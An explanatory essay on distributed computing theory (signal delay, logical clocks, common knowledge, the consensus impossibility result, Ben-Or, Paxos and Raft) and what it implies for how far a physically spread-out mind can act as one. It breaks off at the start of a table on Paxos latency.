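# How far a physically spread-out mind can act as one: what distributed computing theory shows

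## What it means for a spread-out mind to be coherent

A distributed system is a group of computing parts, called nodes, that work together and get information about one another only through messages. Each node has its own processor and memory, and the contents of that memory at a given moment are the node's local state. No node can read another's memory directly, and no part of the system holds a complete and current picture of the whole. Search engines, online shops and cloud storage all run on distributed systems. The mathematical theory of these systems establishes which tasks they can carry out reliably and which are impossible for any program running on them. Lynch (2025) points out in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, a survey of her own and her collaborators' work, that this theory needs different models and techniques from those used for a machine that does one thing after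 another.

A large enough mind is a distributed system. ("Mind" here means anything that takes in information, reasons and acts, whatever it is made of.) How large it must be depends on how fast it runs. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a system as distributed if the time a message takes to arrive, its latency, is not negligible compared with the time between events inside a single part. Even one computer can meet this test, because signals take time to travel between its control unit and its memory. A mind the size of a building meets it if its processors complete many steps in the time a signal takes to cross the building, and a mind the size of a planet or a solar system meets it by a wide margin.

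In the 1990s, futurists on mailing lists were already discussing "Jupiter brains", computers as big as planets, and whether something that large could still act as one mind. A 1999 post by Yudkowsky, *TECH*, treats the physical limits on them as a familiar topic. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) argued that no single processor can grow more powerful indefinitely, so a very large mind has to be many processors working in parallel, with delays between them that no hardware can remove. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, applied distributed computing theory to teams of AI agents built on large language models. Like the parts of a distributed system, these agents keep separate contexts, work at the same time, coordinate through messages and make mistakes.

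Coherence here means how far the parts of a system hold compatible information and take compatible actions. It doesn't mean consciousness, and a coherent mind can have terrible goals.

### Timing, faults and copies

If a mind has one part in Tokyo and another in London, what the two parts can do together depends heavily on what their programs can assume about message delays. Distributed computing theory uses three models of these assumptions.

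In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time limit, the clocks agree, and every node computes at a known rate. If the London node has to report every second and no message can take longer than 200 milliseconds, the Tokyo node can conclude from a missing report that something in London has failed. In an asynchronous system, messages arrive eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. Even after waiting an hour for a report, the Tokyo node can't determine whether the London node has failed or is just slow.

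Real networks mostly fall somewhere between these two cases. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, defined this middle ground in the 1980s. A system is partially synchronous if a limit on delay exists but nobody knows its value, or if the value is known but the limit only starts to hold at some unknown moment. For example, the link between Tokyo and London might lose and delay messages for a while and then settle down, with neither end able to tell that the bad spell is over. Dwork and colleagues rejected the option of picking a generous number and treating any node that misses the deadline as broken, because if the number turns out too small, every node soon counts as broken and the guarantees apply to none of them.

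Whether a system is synchronous depends on whether its message delays have a known limit, not on how long they are. A mind with parts on Earth and Mars could be synchronous if every message arrived within a known number of minutes, while a mind inside one building could be asynchronous if its messages sometimes sat in queues for unpredictable lengths of time. Distance makes a mind slow, but many of the famous impossibility results depend on delays being unpredictable.

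Nodes can also fail. In a crash fault, the mildest kind, London computes correctly until its power fails and sends nothing after that. In a Byzantine fault, the worst kind, a node may do anything. London might send Tokyo one plan and send a third site in São Paulo the opposite plan. The definition places no conditions on the cause, so it covers both a corrupted memory chip and a hostile intruder. Dwork and colleagues also studied omission faults, in which a node follows its program but some messages to or from it are lost.

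Distributed systems usually protect against broken parts by keeping copies, or replicas, of the same data at several nodes. If Tokyo and London each hold the mind's full plan, either can carry on if the other is lost. But the plan changes, and to keep their copies identical, both sites must agree on the changes and apply them in the same order.

Finally, the theory divides the requirements for such a system into safety and liveness. A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens, for example that Tokyo and London never commit to conflicting plans. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as Tokyo and London committing to a plan. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, compares safety to a quiet, uneventful room and liveness to a busy pub. Either is easy to achieve alone, safety by never deciding anything and liveness by having each part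 decide immediately. Liveness sets no deadline, so a decision that arrives after a thousand years satisfies it. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because they show that some systems cannot guarantee a decision even with unlimited time.

Dwork and colleagues noticed that some protocols (the rules nodes follow when they exchange messages) have to be safe even while the network is behaving as badly as possible, although liveness can wait until it calms down. This is true of any protocol that must work whenever the network settles down at some unknown time. Suppose Tokyo and London committed to conflicting plans during a bad spell. The network could still settle down after the conflict, so this would be one of the runs in which the protocol was supposed to work.

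### Four things people mean by unity

The question of whether a mind in two cities is one mind can mean several things, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

They might be asking about shared information, that is, whether Tokyo and London give compatible answers to the same query. Gilbert and Lynch describe a demanding version of this, called atomicity, in which every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between the request and the response. To anyone using the system, one central machine seems to do everything. Weaker versions let the copies lag behind one another in various ways.

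Coherence might also mean reaching one binding decision, a problem computer scientists call consensus. Each node starts with a proposed value. All of them must output the same value, that value must be one that some node proposed, and every working node must eventually output something. The second condition rules out a program that always answers "no", whatever the nodes propose. A looser version, k-set agreement, allows the nodes to end up with as many as k different answers. Gilbert and Lynch report that, without timing guarantees, this is solvable exactly when at most k − 1 nodes can crash, so a mind that can accept two different answers can tolerate one crashed node.

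A third meaning of coherence is that the sites' actions fit together, even if they aren't identical. If Tokyo and London share one telescope, their actions fit together when they don't both try to point it at once and neither waits forever for a turn. Identical information doesn't guarantee this and can make it harder, because two copies with the same data and the same program will both try to point the telescope at the same moment. The sites don't need to make a fresh decision, since they could follow a timetable they received years earlier.

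The last meaning is unified experience, in which a single conscious subject experiences the events in both Tokyo and London. The theorems of distributed computing concern only the other three meanings. Their conditions are about responses, outputs and the use of resources, and a system could meet all of them while having no experience, or two separate streams of it. Drawing a conclusion about consciousness from a theorem about delay would require an extra premise, for instance that the parts of a single experience must share information within a tenth of a second. Such a premise may be true, but it would have to come from philosophy or neuroscience.

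### How to read an impossibility theorem

In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed more than a hundred of the field's negative results and found that they all rest on one idea, the limits of local knowledge. A node acts only on its own state and the messages it has received, so it does the same thing in any two situations that look identical to it. If those situations call for different actions, it will be wrong in one of them.

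One of Lynch's early examples shows the method. In the 1970s Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard studied two processes (running programs) that compete for one resource and coordinate through a single shared memory cell. Each must get a fair turn, and they must never use the resource at the same time. This is possible if the cell can hold three values, but not if it can hold only two. Two values are too few to distinguish all the relevant situations, so the cell must hold the same value, and one of the processes must be in the same state, in two situations that require different behavior. For example, the second process might be using the resource in one situation and not trying to use it in the other. If the first process goes ahead, it causes a collision in the first situation, which violates safety. If it holds back, it waits forever in the second, which violates liveness.

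An impossibility theorem in distributed computing states that, under stated assumptions, no program meets all of a set of requirements in every possible run. People often overlook the words "in every possible run". Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proves the best-known theorem of this kind, that in an asynchronous system every consensus protocol has a possible run that never finishes, even if at most one node is faulty. One endless run is enough to make the theorem true, and that run may require delays so unlucky that only an adversary would arrange them. The theorem applies only to asynchronous systems, and the paper's abstract notes that solutions exist for synchronous ones. It therefore doesn't prove that a spread-out mind could never reach a decision.

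It's nonetheless a strong result, because a negative result, unlike a positive one, is stronger when less has to go wrong. Here the only fault is a crash, and the network loses no messages. If consensus is impossible under those conditions, it's also impossible under harsher ones, such as those that allow Byzantine faults.

Engineers tend to carry on after hearing that their goal is impossible, and Lynch thought this was often reasonable because their goals are somewhat flexible. If they can't have a guarantee for every run, they may accept one that holds with "sufficiently high probability", and researchers have designed protocols that make random choices for this purpose. The theorem is still useful because it leads engineers to state more exactly what they are promising.

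These theorems are all equally certain as mathematics, but they differ in whether anyone can change their assumptions. That difference is the important one for a spread-out mind, and it divides the results into three classes.

Some limits apply to any mind with separated parts, however intelligent it is and whatever program it runs. No signal travels faster than light, and no part can act on information that hasn't reached it.

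Other limits no longer apply when an assumption changes. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues is one of these, because it assumes a network with no limit on delay. Partial synchrony is the standard way around it. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007) credited the winning paper, by Dwork and colleagues, with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems that stay safe at all times and make progress in stable periods.

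Consensus is possible in a synchronous system, but Gilbert and Lynch note that it takes f + 1 rounds if up to f nodes may crash. In each round, every node sends its messages and receives everyone else's. A mind that wants to be sure its parts can agree despite up to three crashes therefore has to allow for four rounds, and each round is slow if the parts are far apart.

A single problem can involve more than one class. Partial synchrony removes the impossibility of consensus, but Dwork and colleagues proved that the system needs at least 2t + 1 nodes to survive t crashes, or three nodes to survive one. A mind with parts only in Tokyo and London therefore can't guarantee consensus if either part may crash. If London goes silent, Tokyo must at some point decide alone in case London has crashed. But London may be running normally behind a slow link and may follow the same rule to a different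 decision. With a third site, each decision can require the support of two of the three sites, and any two such pairs share a site.

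## Signal delay and what distant parts can know about each other

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and no signal goes faster. A message between opposite sides of a ball of radius R therefore takes at least 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, starts from this figure. The average delay between two random points in the ball is 36R/(35c), about 3% more than the time light takes to travel one radius.

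To measure how much a delay matters, Sandberg divides it by the length of one local processing step. If the ratio is about 1, a signal from the far side is one step old when it arrives. At a ratio of a million, the receiving part takes a million steps while the signal travels. To keep the ratio at 1 or below, a mind with steps of length t can have a radius of at most tc/2. With nanosecond steps that is 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if each step has to wait for a signal to make a round trip. A signal takes 0.04 seconds to cross a planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth, so a mind that size can take only about 25 steps a second within the same limit.

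Real signals are often slower than this. Sandberg assumes that signals cross a computer chip at a tenth of light speed, which takes about 0.3 nanoseconds. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, and cables go around the Earth, not through it. A message to the opposite side of the world covers about 20,000 kilometres of cable, which takes 100 milliseconds.

These delays matter most when each message depends on the reply to the one before. The table shows how long 1,000 such exchanges take if every reply is sent as soon as the message arrives.

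| Distance | One-way delay | Nanosecond steps in that time | 1,000 dependent exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 | 0.6 microseconds |
| Across a data centre (300 metres of fibre) | 1.5 microseconds | 1,500 | 3 milliseconds |
| To the far side of the Earth (20,000 km of fibre) | 0.1 seconds | 100 million | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Earth to Mars, at their closest | 3 minutes | 180 billion | 4 days |
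| Earth to Mars, at their farthest | 22 minutes | 1.3 trillion | 1 month |

Engineering can't reduce the delay in each row below a fixed minimum, but the last column also depends on how the mind organizes its work. If the 1,000 questions don't depend on one another, Tokyo can send them all at once and wait for a single round trip. Faster processors don't shorten the delay, and they lose more potential steps while waiting. Helland (2016), in *Standing on Distributed Shoulders of Giants*, observed that computing power, memory and bandwidth keep growing while latency hardly falls, so computers waste more and more instructions waiting for data.

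A slow mind can be very large. Sandberg estimated in 1999 that a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down, because a human mind takes hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole. By the same arithmetic, a mind running a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres.

### How much of a giant mind would be wiring

Connecting distant parts also takes up space. Sandberg's 1999 paper explores this with a sketch of a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its nodes take one step per picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond), so each can be at most 0.3 millimetres across for a signal to cross it in one step. Zeus has 5 × 10³⁷ of these nodes. Each node has about 100 links, nearly all to close neighbours, and only 1% of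 the links are long. This is a "small-world" network, in which a short chain of intermediaries connects any two nodes.

Even so, the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, because the long links are so long. There is one for every two nodes, and each link is only about a tenth of a micrometre thick but 12,000 kilometres long on average. All the processing and memory fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres deep, and cable fills the rest of the planet.

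This figure depends on Sandberg's assumptions. If only 0.1% of the links were long, the wiring would take up 220 times the space of the nodes instead of 2,200, though messages between distant nodes would have to share fewer lines. The growth of wiring with size is harder to avoid. If every node keeps the same number of long links, doubling the radius gives eight times as many nodes and sixteen times as much wiring, because the links also become twice as long. A designer can avoid this by using fewer long links per node as the mind grows, but its distant regions will then interact less and less.

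### Before, after and neither

People on Earth see the sun as it was eight minutes ago. Helland remarks that if it had blown up five minutes ago, we wouldn't know for another three. Astronomers know how old their view of the sun is, but in a network with unpredictable delays, a node often can't determine the age of the information it receives.

Tokyo therefore can't find out what London is doing now. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, replaced this question with one that the nodes can answer. By his definition, event a "happened before" event b in any of three cases:

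- a and b occur at the same node, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the arrival of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

In Lamport's ordering, event a happened before event b if a could have influenced b. If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, even if a clock would show different times for them. This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of events and leaves others unranked. Special relativity has a similar order, but it counts any signal that could have passed between two events, while Lamport counts only the messages that nodes actually sent.

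The unranked stretch can be long. Suppose a round trip between Tokyo and London takes 200 milliseconds. Then for any moment in Tokyo, there is a period of at least 200 milliseconds in which nothing London does can influence that moment or be influenced by it. A London processor with nanosecond steps takes 200 million steps in that time, and none of them ranks before or after the moment in Tokyo.

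Parts that need a single order can still construct one. In Lamport's scheme, each node keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number if it isn't already higher. If Tokyo sends a message at count 40 while London's counter stands at 12, London jumps to 41. An event that happened before another always gets the lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that an event happened before another, since an event numbered 15 in Tokyo and one numbered 20 in London may be concurrent. To order all events, the nodes sort them by number and break ties with a fixed ranking of the nodes. The order of concurrent events is arbitrary, but every node arrives at the same one.

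Lamport used this to let nodes share a resource without a central scheduler. Suppose Tokyo, London and São Paulo share a telescope. A site that wants to use it sends a numbered request to the other two, which acknowledge it, and every site keeps a list of open requests. Tokyo may use the telescope once its request is the earliest on its list and it has received a message with a later number from both other sites. If messages between any two sites arrive in the order they were sent, no earlier request can still be on its way. When Tokyo has finished, it tells the others to remove its request. Two sites never use the telescope at once, and each site eventually gets its turn.

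The scheme has two weaknesses. If one site stops sending messages, the other sites wait forever. The logical clocks also don't account for any influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The second request can still get the lower number, because no message inside the system connected the two.

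Physical clocks solve the telephone problem if they agree closely enough. Lamport showed that, apart from a tiny correction for drift, two clocks must differ by less than the shortest time any influence could take to travel between them. Light would take about 29 milliseconds to travel in a straight line through the Earth from Tokyo to London, so clocks that agree to within 28 milliseconds would give a cause in one city an earlier time than its effect in the other. The requirement is easier to meet over longer distances, because influences take longer to arrive.

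### Two generals and a messenger

A sender can't tell from an agreed order of events whether its last message arrived. Computer scientists have studied the consequences since the 1970s through a puzzle about two generals. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the puzzle in detail.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either would lose alone. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too.

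General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. General B therefore sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B knows that A will attack only if the acknowledgement got through, and B can't tell whether it did. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would be in doubt, because whoever sent the last message never knows whether it arrived.

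This shows only that one way of exchanging messages fails. To rule out every other way, suppose that some protocol works, and take the run that ends in an attack after the fewest delivered messages. If the enemy had captured the messenger carrying the last of those messages, and nothing had got through afterwards, the sender would have seen exactly the same things and would still attack. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other would attack too. The generals would then have attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of run. The only exception is a run in which they attack after no delivered messages, and in that run B has never heard of the plan.

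In Halpern and Moses's version, every messenger arrives safely that night, but the generals still can't attack because a messenger could have been captured. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them, since the proof relies only on what each general has seen.

The result does depend on the generals requiring certainty. Suppose each messenger has an even chance of getting through, independently of the others. General A could send ten with the same order and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then less than one in a thousand, and sending more messengers would reduce it further. A mind that can accept a small, known risk of its parts failing to act together can therefore coordinate them over an unreliable link.

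### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses traced the generals' failure to a lack of common knowledge, which the generals can never acquire. They say a node knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with what the node has observed. By this definition, a node knows everything that follows from its observations, however hard it would be to work out. If a node can't do something even with that much knowledge, a better program won't enable it to.

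A group can know a fact at different levels. Everyone may know it, everyone may also know that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level, without end.

The extra levels can matter a great deal. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and the children answer honestly and all at once. If he says nothing else, no child can ever answer yes. But suppose he first announces that at least one child is muddy, which they all know already. Everyone answers no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself. Alice learned nothing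 new about the mud from the announcement, but she learned that Bob knew at least one child was muddy. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped.

The children's problem needs only a finite number of levels of knowledge, which enough messages can supply, but the generals need every level. If a protocol never lets one general attack alone, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too. Each also knows that the other knows this, and so on through every further level. Since a delivered message adds at most one level, no number of messages is enough.

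Halpern and Moses proved that over unreliable links, messages can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without them. The same is true in an asynchronous system, even though every message arrives.

A known limit on delay isn't enough by itself to make a message common knowledge. Suppose every message from Tokyo to London takes either 100 or 101 milliseconds, both sites know this, and Tokyo sends a message with no timestamp. After 101 milliseconds, Tokyo knows that London has it. London can't tell how long the message took. If it took 100 milliseconds, Tokyo won't be sure it arrived until a millisecond later, so London must wait that long to know that Tokyo is sure. Tokyo doesn't know exactly when London started waiting, so it can't be sure the wait is over until 102 milliseconds after sending. Each further round of "Tokyo knows that London knows" takes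 another millisecond. After an hour, the sites have completed about 3.6 million rounds, and the message still isn't common knowledge.

The difficulty comes entirely from that one millisecond of uncertainty, not from the length of the delay. If every message took exactly 101 milliseconds to arrive, the fact that Tokyo had sent the message would become common knowledge 101 milliseconds later.

Any uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge, because every part has to gain it at the same instant. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. The part in Tokyo therefore can't gain it even a microsecond before the part in London, since during that microsecond the fact wouldn't yet be common knowledge and Tokyo would be wrong to think it was. Parts need common knowledge to act together at exactly the same moment, but they can only gain it if they all change at exactly the same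 moment. Real systems always have some uncertainty about when nodes start up and when messages arrive, so Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, they can never gain common knowledge. Nor can people, because they never all understand an announcement at precisely the same moment.

### What the parts can have instead

Halpern and Moses point out that distributed systems coordinate all the time. They see no conflict with their theorem, because most joint actions don't have to be exactly simultaneous. They defined weaker forms of common knowledge that are enough for looser kinds of coordination.

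If a broadcast is guaranteed to reach every node within a short interval, such as one millisecond, its contents become common knowledge within that time window. A node that receives the broadcast knows that all the others will have it within a millisecond of that moment, and that they can all rely on the same guarantee. The nodes can then coordinate actions to within a millisecond of each other. This requires a limit on how much delivery times can vary, which an asynchronous network doesn't have.

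An asynchronous network that loses no messages can still provide eventual common knowledge, in which everyone will come to know the fact eventually, with no deadline. That is enough if all the parts of a mind must adopt a new plan sooner or later and the order doesn't matter. Eventual common knowledge isn't possible over links that may lose messages forever. Halpern and Moses showed that the two generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

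With timestamped common knowledge, every node knows the fact when its own clock shows a certain time. Tokyo might send London a message that states when it was sent and a time by which it is sure to have arrived on both clocks. Each site can then act on the message when its own clock reaches that time. This amounts to true common knowledge if the clocks agree perfectly. If they agree to within a millisecond, it gives common knowledge within a one-millisecond window, even if the message could have taken anywhere from 100 to 500 milliseconds. Synchronised clocks let distant parts act almost simultaneously over links with uneven delays, which is one reason some worldwide databases use atomic clocks.

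Clocks alone don't help the generals, however, because the order to attack may never arrive. A plan made before they separated would help. Halpern and Moses note that information placed in every node before it joins the system can be common knowledge from the start. If both generals had left camp with orders to attack at dawn and with perfect clocks, they could have attacked together without sending a message. A spread-out mind can likewise give all its parts the same goals, rules and timetable in advance. Unreliable links only prevent it from adding to this common knowledge later, when something happens that nobody planned for.

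### Fast parts in a slow whole

Sandberg proposes handling delay by letting the whole mind run more slowly than its parts. A large system can consist of small units that each stay synchronised internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale. Groups of these units can form larger and slower units, and so on up to the whole. A unit a few centimetres across could take a step every nanosecond, while the planet-sized system it belonged to took 25 steps a second.

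Sandberg's 1999 paper bases this on the human brain, in which fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement and slower ones step in when necessary. He conjectured that a mind with more levels could be much larger and still be unified at the top. Its highest levels would be slow, but this might not be noticeable at those levels, because the lower ones would already have done most of the processing. He didn't show that such a mind would stay unified. A unit that takes one step per nanosecond takes 40 million steps between two planet-wide steps, and during that time it has to act on old information from the far side.

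Slowing the parts down would allow larger synchronised units, and Sandberg adds in a later post that slower components also give off much less heat. In his model, running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat per unit of volume by a factor of 1,000, so a system that cools itself only by radiating from its surface can have 1,000 times the radius before it overheats. But the radius of the largest unit that can stay synchronised grows only about 32 times, so a mind that expanded to the full 1,000 times would have over 30,000 times as many separate units to coordinate.

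## Reaching one decision when messages have no time limit

The parts of a mind can settle on one plan without common knowledge, because they don't have to adopt it at the same instant. They only need consensus, which requires agreement (no two parts decide on different values), validity (some part proposed the value they decide on) and termination (every working part eventually decides).

Consensus is easy if no node ever fails, even when messages can take any length of time. Every node sends its proposal to all the others, waits until it has received all of theirs, and applies a fixed rule, such as picking the most common proposal.

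This fails if a node may crash, because the others could wait forever for its proposal. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues shows that no deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, fixes the problem in an asynchronous system.

In this model, the nodes have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash, but they have nearly every other advantage. The network delivers each message exactly once and uncorrupted, though perhaps late and out of order. Nodes can have unlimited memory and infinitely many internal states, so more intelligent nodes wouldn't help. The termination requirement is also weaker than usual, since only one node has to decide.

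### Why a decision can stay open forever

The proof uses an imaginary scheduler who sees the whole system and chooses which node takes the next step and which waiting message it receives. The scheduler can delay any message but must eventually deliver it. A state is undecided, or bivalent, if it could lead to either of two outcomes, depending on the scheduler's later choices. If only one outcome is still possible, the state is settled, even if no node can detect this yet. The scheduler tries to keep the system undecided forever.

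Suppose Tokyo, London and São Paulo are voting on whether to move a telescope. The scheduler needs to start from an undecided state, meaning one where the votes alone don't fix the outcome. Suppose there were no such state. Three "no" votes must lead to no, and three "yes" votes to yes, so if the sites switch from no to yes one at a time, one of those switches must flip the outcome. Say it is London's. London may crash before it sends anything, and Tokyo and São Paulo must then decide without it. They have the same information whichever way London was going to vote, so they make the same decision in both cases. The flip is therefore impossible, and some starting state must be undecided.

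The scheduler also has to deliver every message without settling the outcome. Fischer and colleagues showed that when a message is waiting for London, the scheduler can always deliver it and leave the system undecided, though it may have to let other steps happen first.

To see why, suppose that delivering the message would settle the outcome whenever it happened. Both outcomes are still possible, so delivery would lead to no at some moments and yes at others. Some single step must then change the result, say from no if the message is delivered just before that step to yes if it is delivered just after.

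If the step happens in Tokyo, it can't matter whether it comes before or after London's message, because neither site has received news of what the other just did. Both orders produce the same state, which can't be settled on both no and yes.

If the step happens in London, suppose London goes silent just before it. Tokyo and São Paulo can't tell whether London has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. If they decide yes, London may only have been slow and may receive the message first, which makes the outcome no. If they decide no, London may take the other step first and then receive the message, which makes the outcome yes. Both cases contradict what the two sites decided, so no such step can exist, and the scheduler can always keep the outcome open.

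The proof works because a slow site looks the same as a crashed one. The other sites must eventually stop waiting for London in case it has crashed, but they risk contradicting it if it's still running.

The scheduler completes the endless run by giving each site a turn, delivering its oldest message when doing so leaves the decision open, and repeating this forever. Every message arrives and no site crashes. The scheduler can still prevent a decision because the protocol must be able to decide even if any one site crashes.

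The timing of crashes also matters. Fischer and colleagues gave a protocol that always reaches a decision even if some nodes have crashed before it starts, provided that more than half are working and none crashes later. Each node waits until it has received messages from enough others to make up a majority. The nodes then exchange lists of the senders, which lets them all identify the same group of nodes and apply a fixed rule to that group's proposals.

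Database engineers had already run into this problem. When a transaction involves several machines, all of them must carry it out or none can. The asynchronous protocols for this all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow machine could hold up the rest indefinitely. The theorem confirmed that every such protocol must have one.

### Ways around the theorem

Fischer and colleagues called for models with more realistic timing and for less strict requirements, and researchers found solutions of both kinds.

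Partial synchrony stops the scheduler from delaying messages without limit. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, a node tries to get the others to adopt one value and decides on it once enough of them confirm that they have. These attempts may fail before the limit on delay takes hold. Once it does, all working nodes decide within a time that depends on the number of nodes and the size of the limit. The limit only has to hold until they have decided.

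Consensus also depends on how fast nodes run relative to one another. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that consensus is impossible, even with a single crash, if there is no limit on message delay or on how much faster one node can run than another. A mind with a perfect network could therefore still stall if one of its parts might pause for any length of time.

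Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, kept the asynchronous model but gave each node a failure detector, which lists the other nodes it suspects of having crashed. The lists can be wrong and can differ between nodes. The weakest kind of detector they studied has to meet two conditions after some unknown moment: for each crashed node, at least one working node suspects it permanently, and at least one working node is not suspected by any working node. The detectors can go on wrongly suspecting all the other working nodes forever. Such detectors are still enough for consensus if a majority of the nodes keep working.

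Most failure detectors use timeouts. Each site regularly sends a message to show that it's running. If Tokyo receives nothing from London for one second, it adds London to its list of suspected sites. If a message then arrives, Tokyo takes London off the list and waits two seconds next time. In a truly asynchronous system, no program can guarantee that the waits will ever be long enough, because such a program could be used to solve consensus, which is impossible there. In many real networks, the waits do become long enough. If they don't, the sites may never decide, but they won't make conflicting decisions.

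The third way around the theorem is to let the nodes make random choices. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, designed a protocol that needs no timing assumptions at all. With five sites, of which up to two may crash, each round has two stages:

1. Every site sends its vote to all the others and waits for three votes, counting its own. If all three match, it sends out a message backing that value. Otherwise it sends a blank message.
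2. Every site waits for three of these second messages. If all three back the same value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it adopts the value as its vote for the next round. If all three are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

Two sites can't back different values in the same round, because each value would need three of the five votes. If one site decides yes, three sites must have backed yes. Every other site hears from three of the five, so it hears from at least one of those three and adopts yes. In the next round, all the sites vote yes and decide.

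If all five sites flip coins, they get the same result one time in 16, and the next round ends in a decision. Ben-Or proved that the sites decide with probability 1, even against a scheduler that has full information about the system. An endless run is still possible, as the theorem requires, but its probability is zero. The expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, but it stays constant if the number of faulty nodes grows no faster than the square root of the total.

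### Paxos with two of five sites down

Most practical consensus systems use Paxos or a protocol influenced by it. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) derives the protocol from the idea that a value is chosen once a majority of nodes have accepted it. Such a majority is a quorum, a set of nodes large enough to overlap with any other quorum. With five nodes, a quorum is three, because any two groups of three must share at least one node.

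Suppose a mind has sites in Tokyo, London, São Paulo, Nairobi and Sydney, and must decide where to point its telescope. Nairobi and Sydney are down. Tokyo wants to look at Jupiter.

1. Tokyo picks a proposal number that no other site can use, say 1, and asks the others to prepare for it.
2. London and São Paulo promise to reject any proposal with a lower number. They also report the highest-numbered proposal they have already accepted, but so far there is none. Tokyo makes the same promise itself, which completes the quorum.
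3. Since nobody reported an earlier proposal, Tokyo is free to propose Jupiter. It asks the others to accept Jupiter under number 1.
4. London and São Paulo accept, and so does Tokyo. The mind has now chosen Jupiter, although no site knows this until it hears about the acceptances.

Suppose Tokyo and London then crash, while Nairobi and Sydney come back having received no messages about proposal 1. Nairobi starts proposal 2, initially for Saturn. It needs promises from three sites, and only São Paulo, Sydney and Nairobi itself are running. São Paulo reports that it accepted Jupiter under proposal 1. Paxos requires Nairobi to propose the value from the highest-numbered accepted proposal that any of them reports, so it proposes Jupiter.

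Any other quorum would also have included at least one of the three sites that accepted Jupiter. Every later proposal must therefore carry the same value, and a site can safely rely on the highest-numbered report. Without the promises, a delayed request for a different value could arrive after Nairobi had checked and complete a second majority.

Each site must write its promises and acceptances to permanent storage before it replies. If São Paulo lost its record of Jupiter when it restarted, Nairobi could get Saturn chosen.

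### When two leaders compete

Two sites can block each other. Suppose Tokyo gets its promises for proposal 1, but London gets promises for proposal 2 before Tokyo's requests to accept arrive. The other sites reject Tokyo's requests, so Tokyo starts again with proposal 3 and gets promises in time to block London's requests. This can go on forever, as in the endless run in the theorem, so the sites may never choose a value, though they will never choose two different ones.

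The usual remedy is to have a single leader make all the proposals. The sites must then agree on a leader, and Lamport points out that the theorem applies to that agreement too. A reliable election needs either random choices or real time, such as timeouts. But in Paxos a failed election can't cause conflicting decisions, even if it leaves several leaders or none.

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a protocol that uses both timeouts and random choices. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. If a site receives no message from the leader for a randomly chosen time, it starts a new term and asks for votes. Each site votes at most once per term, and a candidate needs three of the five votes. Two candidates can't both win the same term, because their majorities would share at least one site, which would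 have had to vote twice. If the vote splits, the term ends without a leader and another begins. The random waits make split votes less likely, because one site is likely to start well before the others.

Suppose Tokyo leads term 3, stops sending messages, and resumes after London has won term 4. For a moment, both sites act as leader. But Tokyo's requests still carry the number 3, so the three sites that elected London reject them. Tokyo can get at most two acceptances, including its own, and it steps down when it receives the higher number.

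Raft also ensures that a new leader already has all the earlier decisions. Each site keeps a log of decisions and votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. A decision counts once a majority of sites has stored it. Any majority that elects a leader therefore includes at least one site that has stored the decision, and that site won't vote for a candidate without it.

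### How long a decision takes

Lamport (2000), in *Lower Bounds on Consensus*, measured how long a protocol takes by its longest chain of messages in which each must wait for the one before it. The table applies this measure to Paxos, assuming every message takes 100 milliseconds and ignoring processing time.

| Situation | Chain of messages | Delays | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
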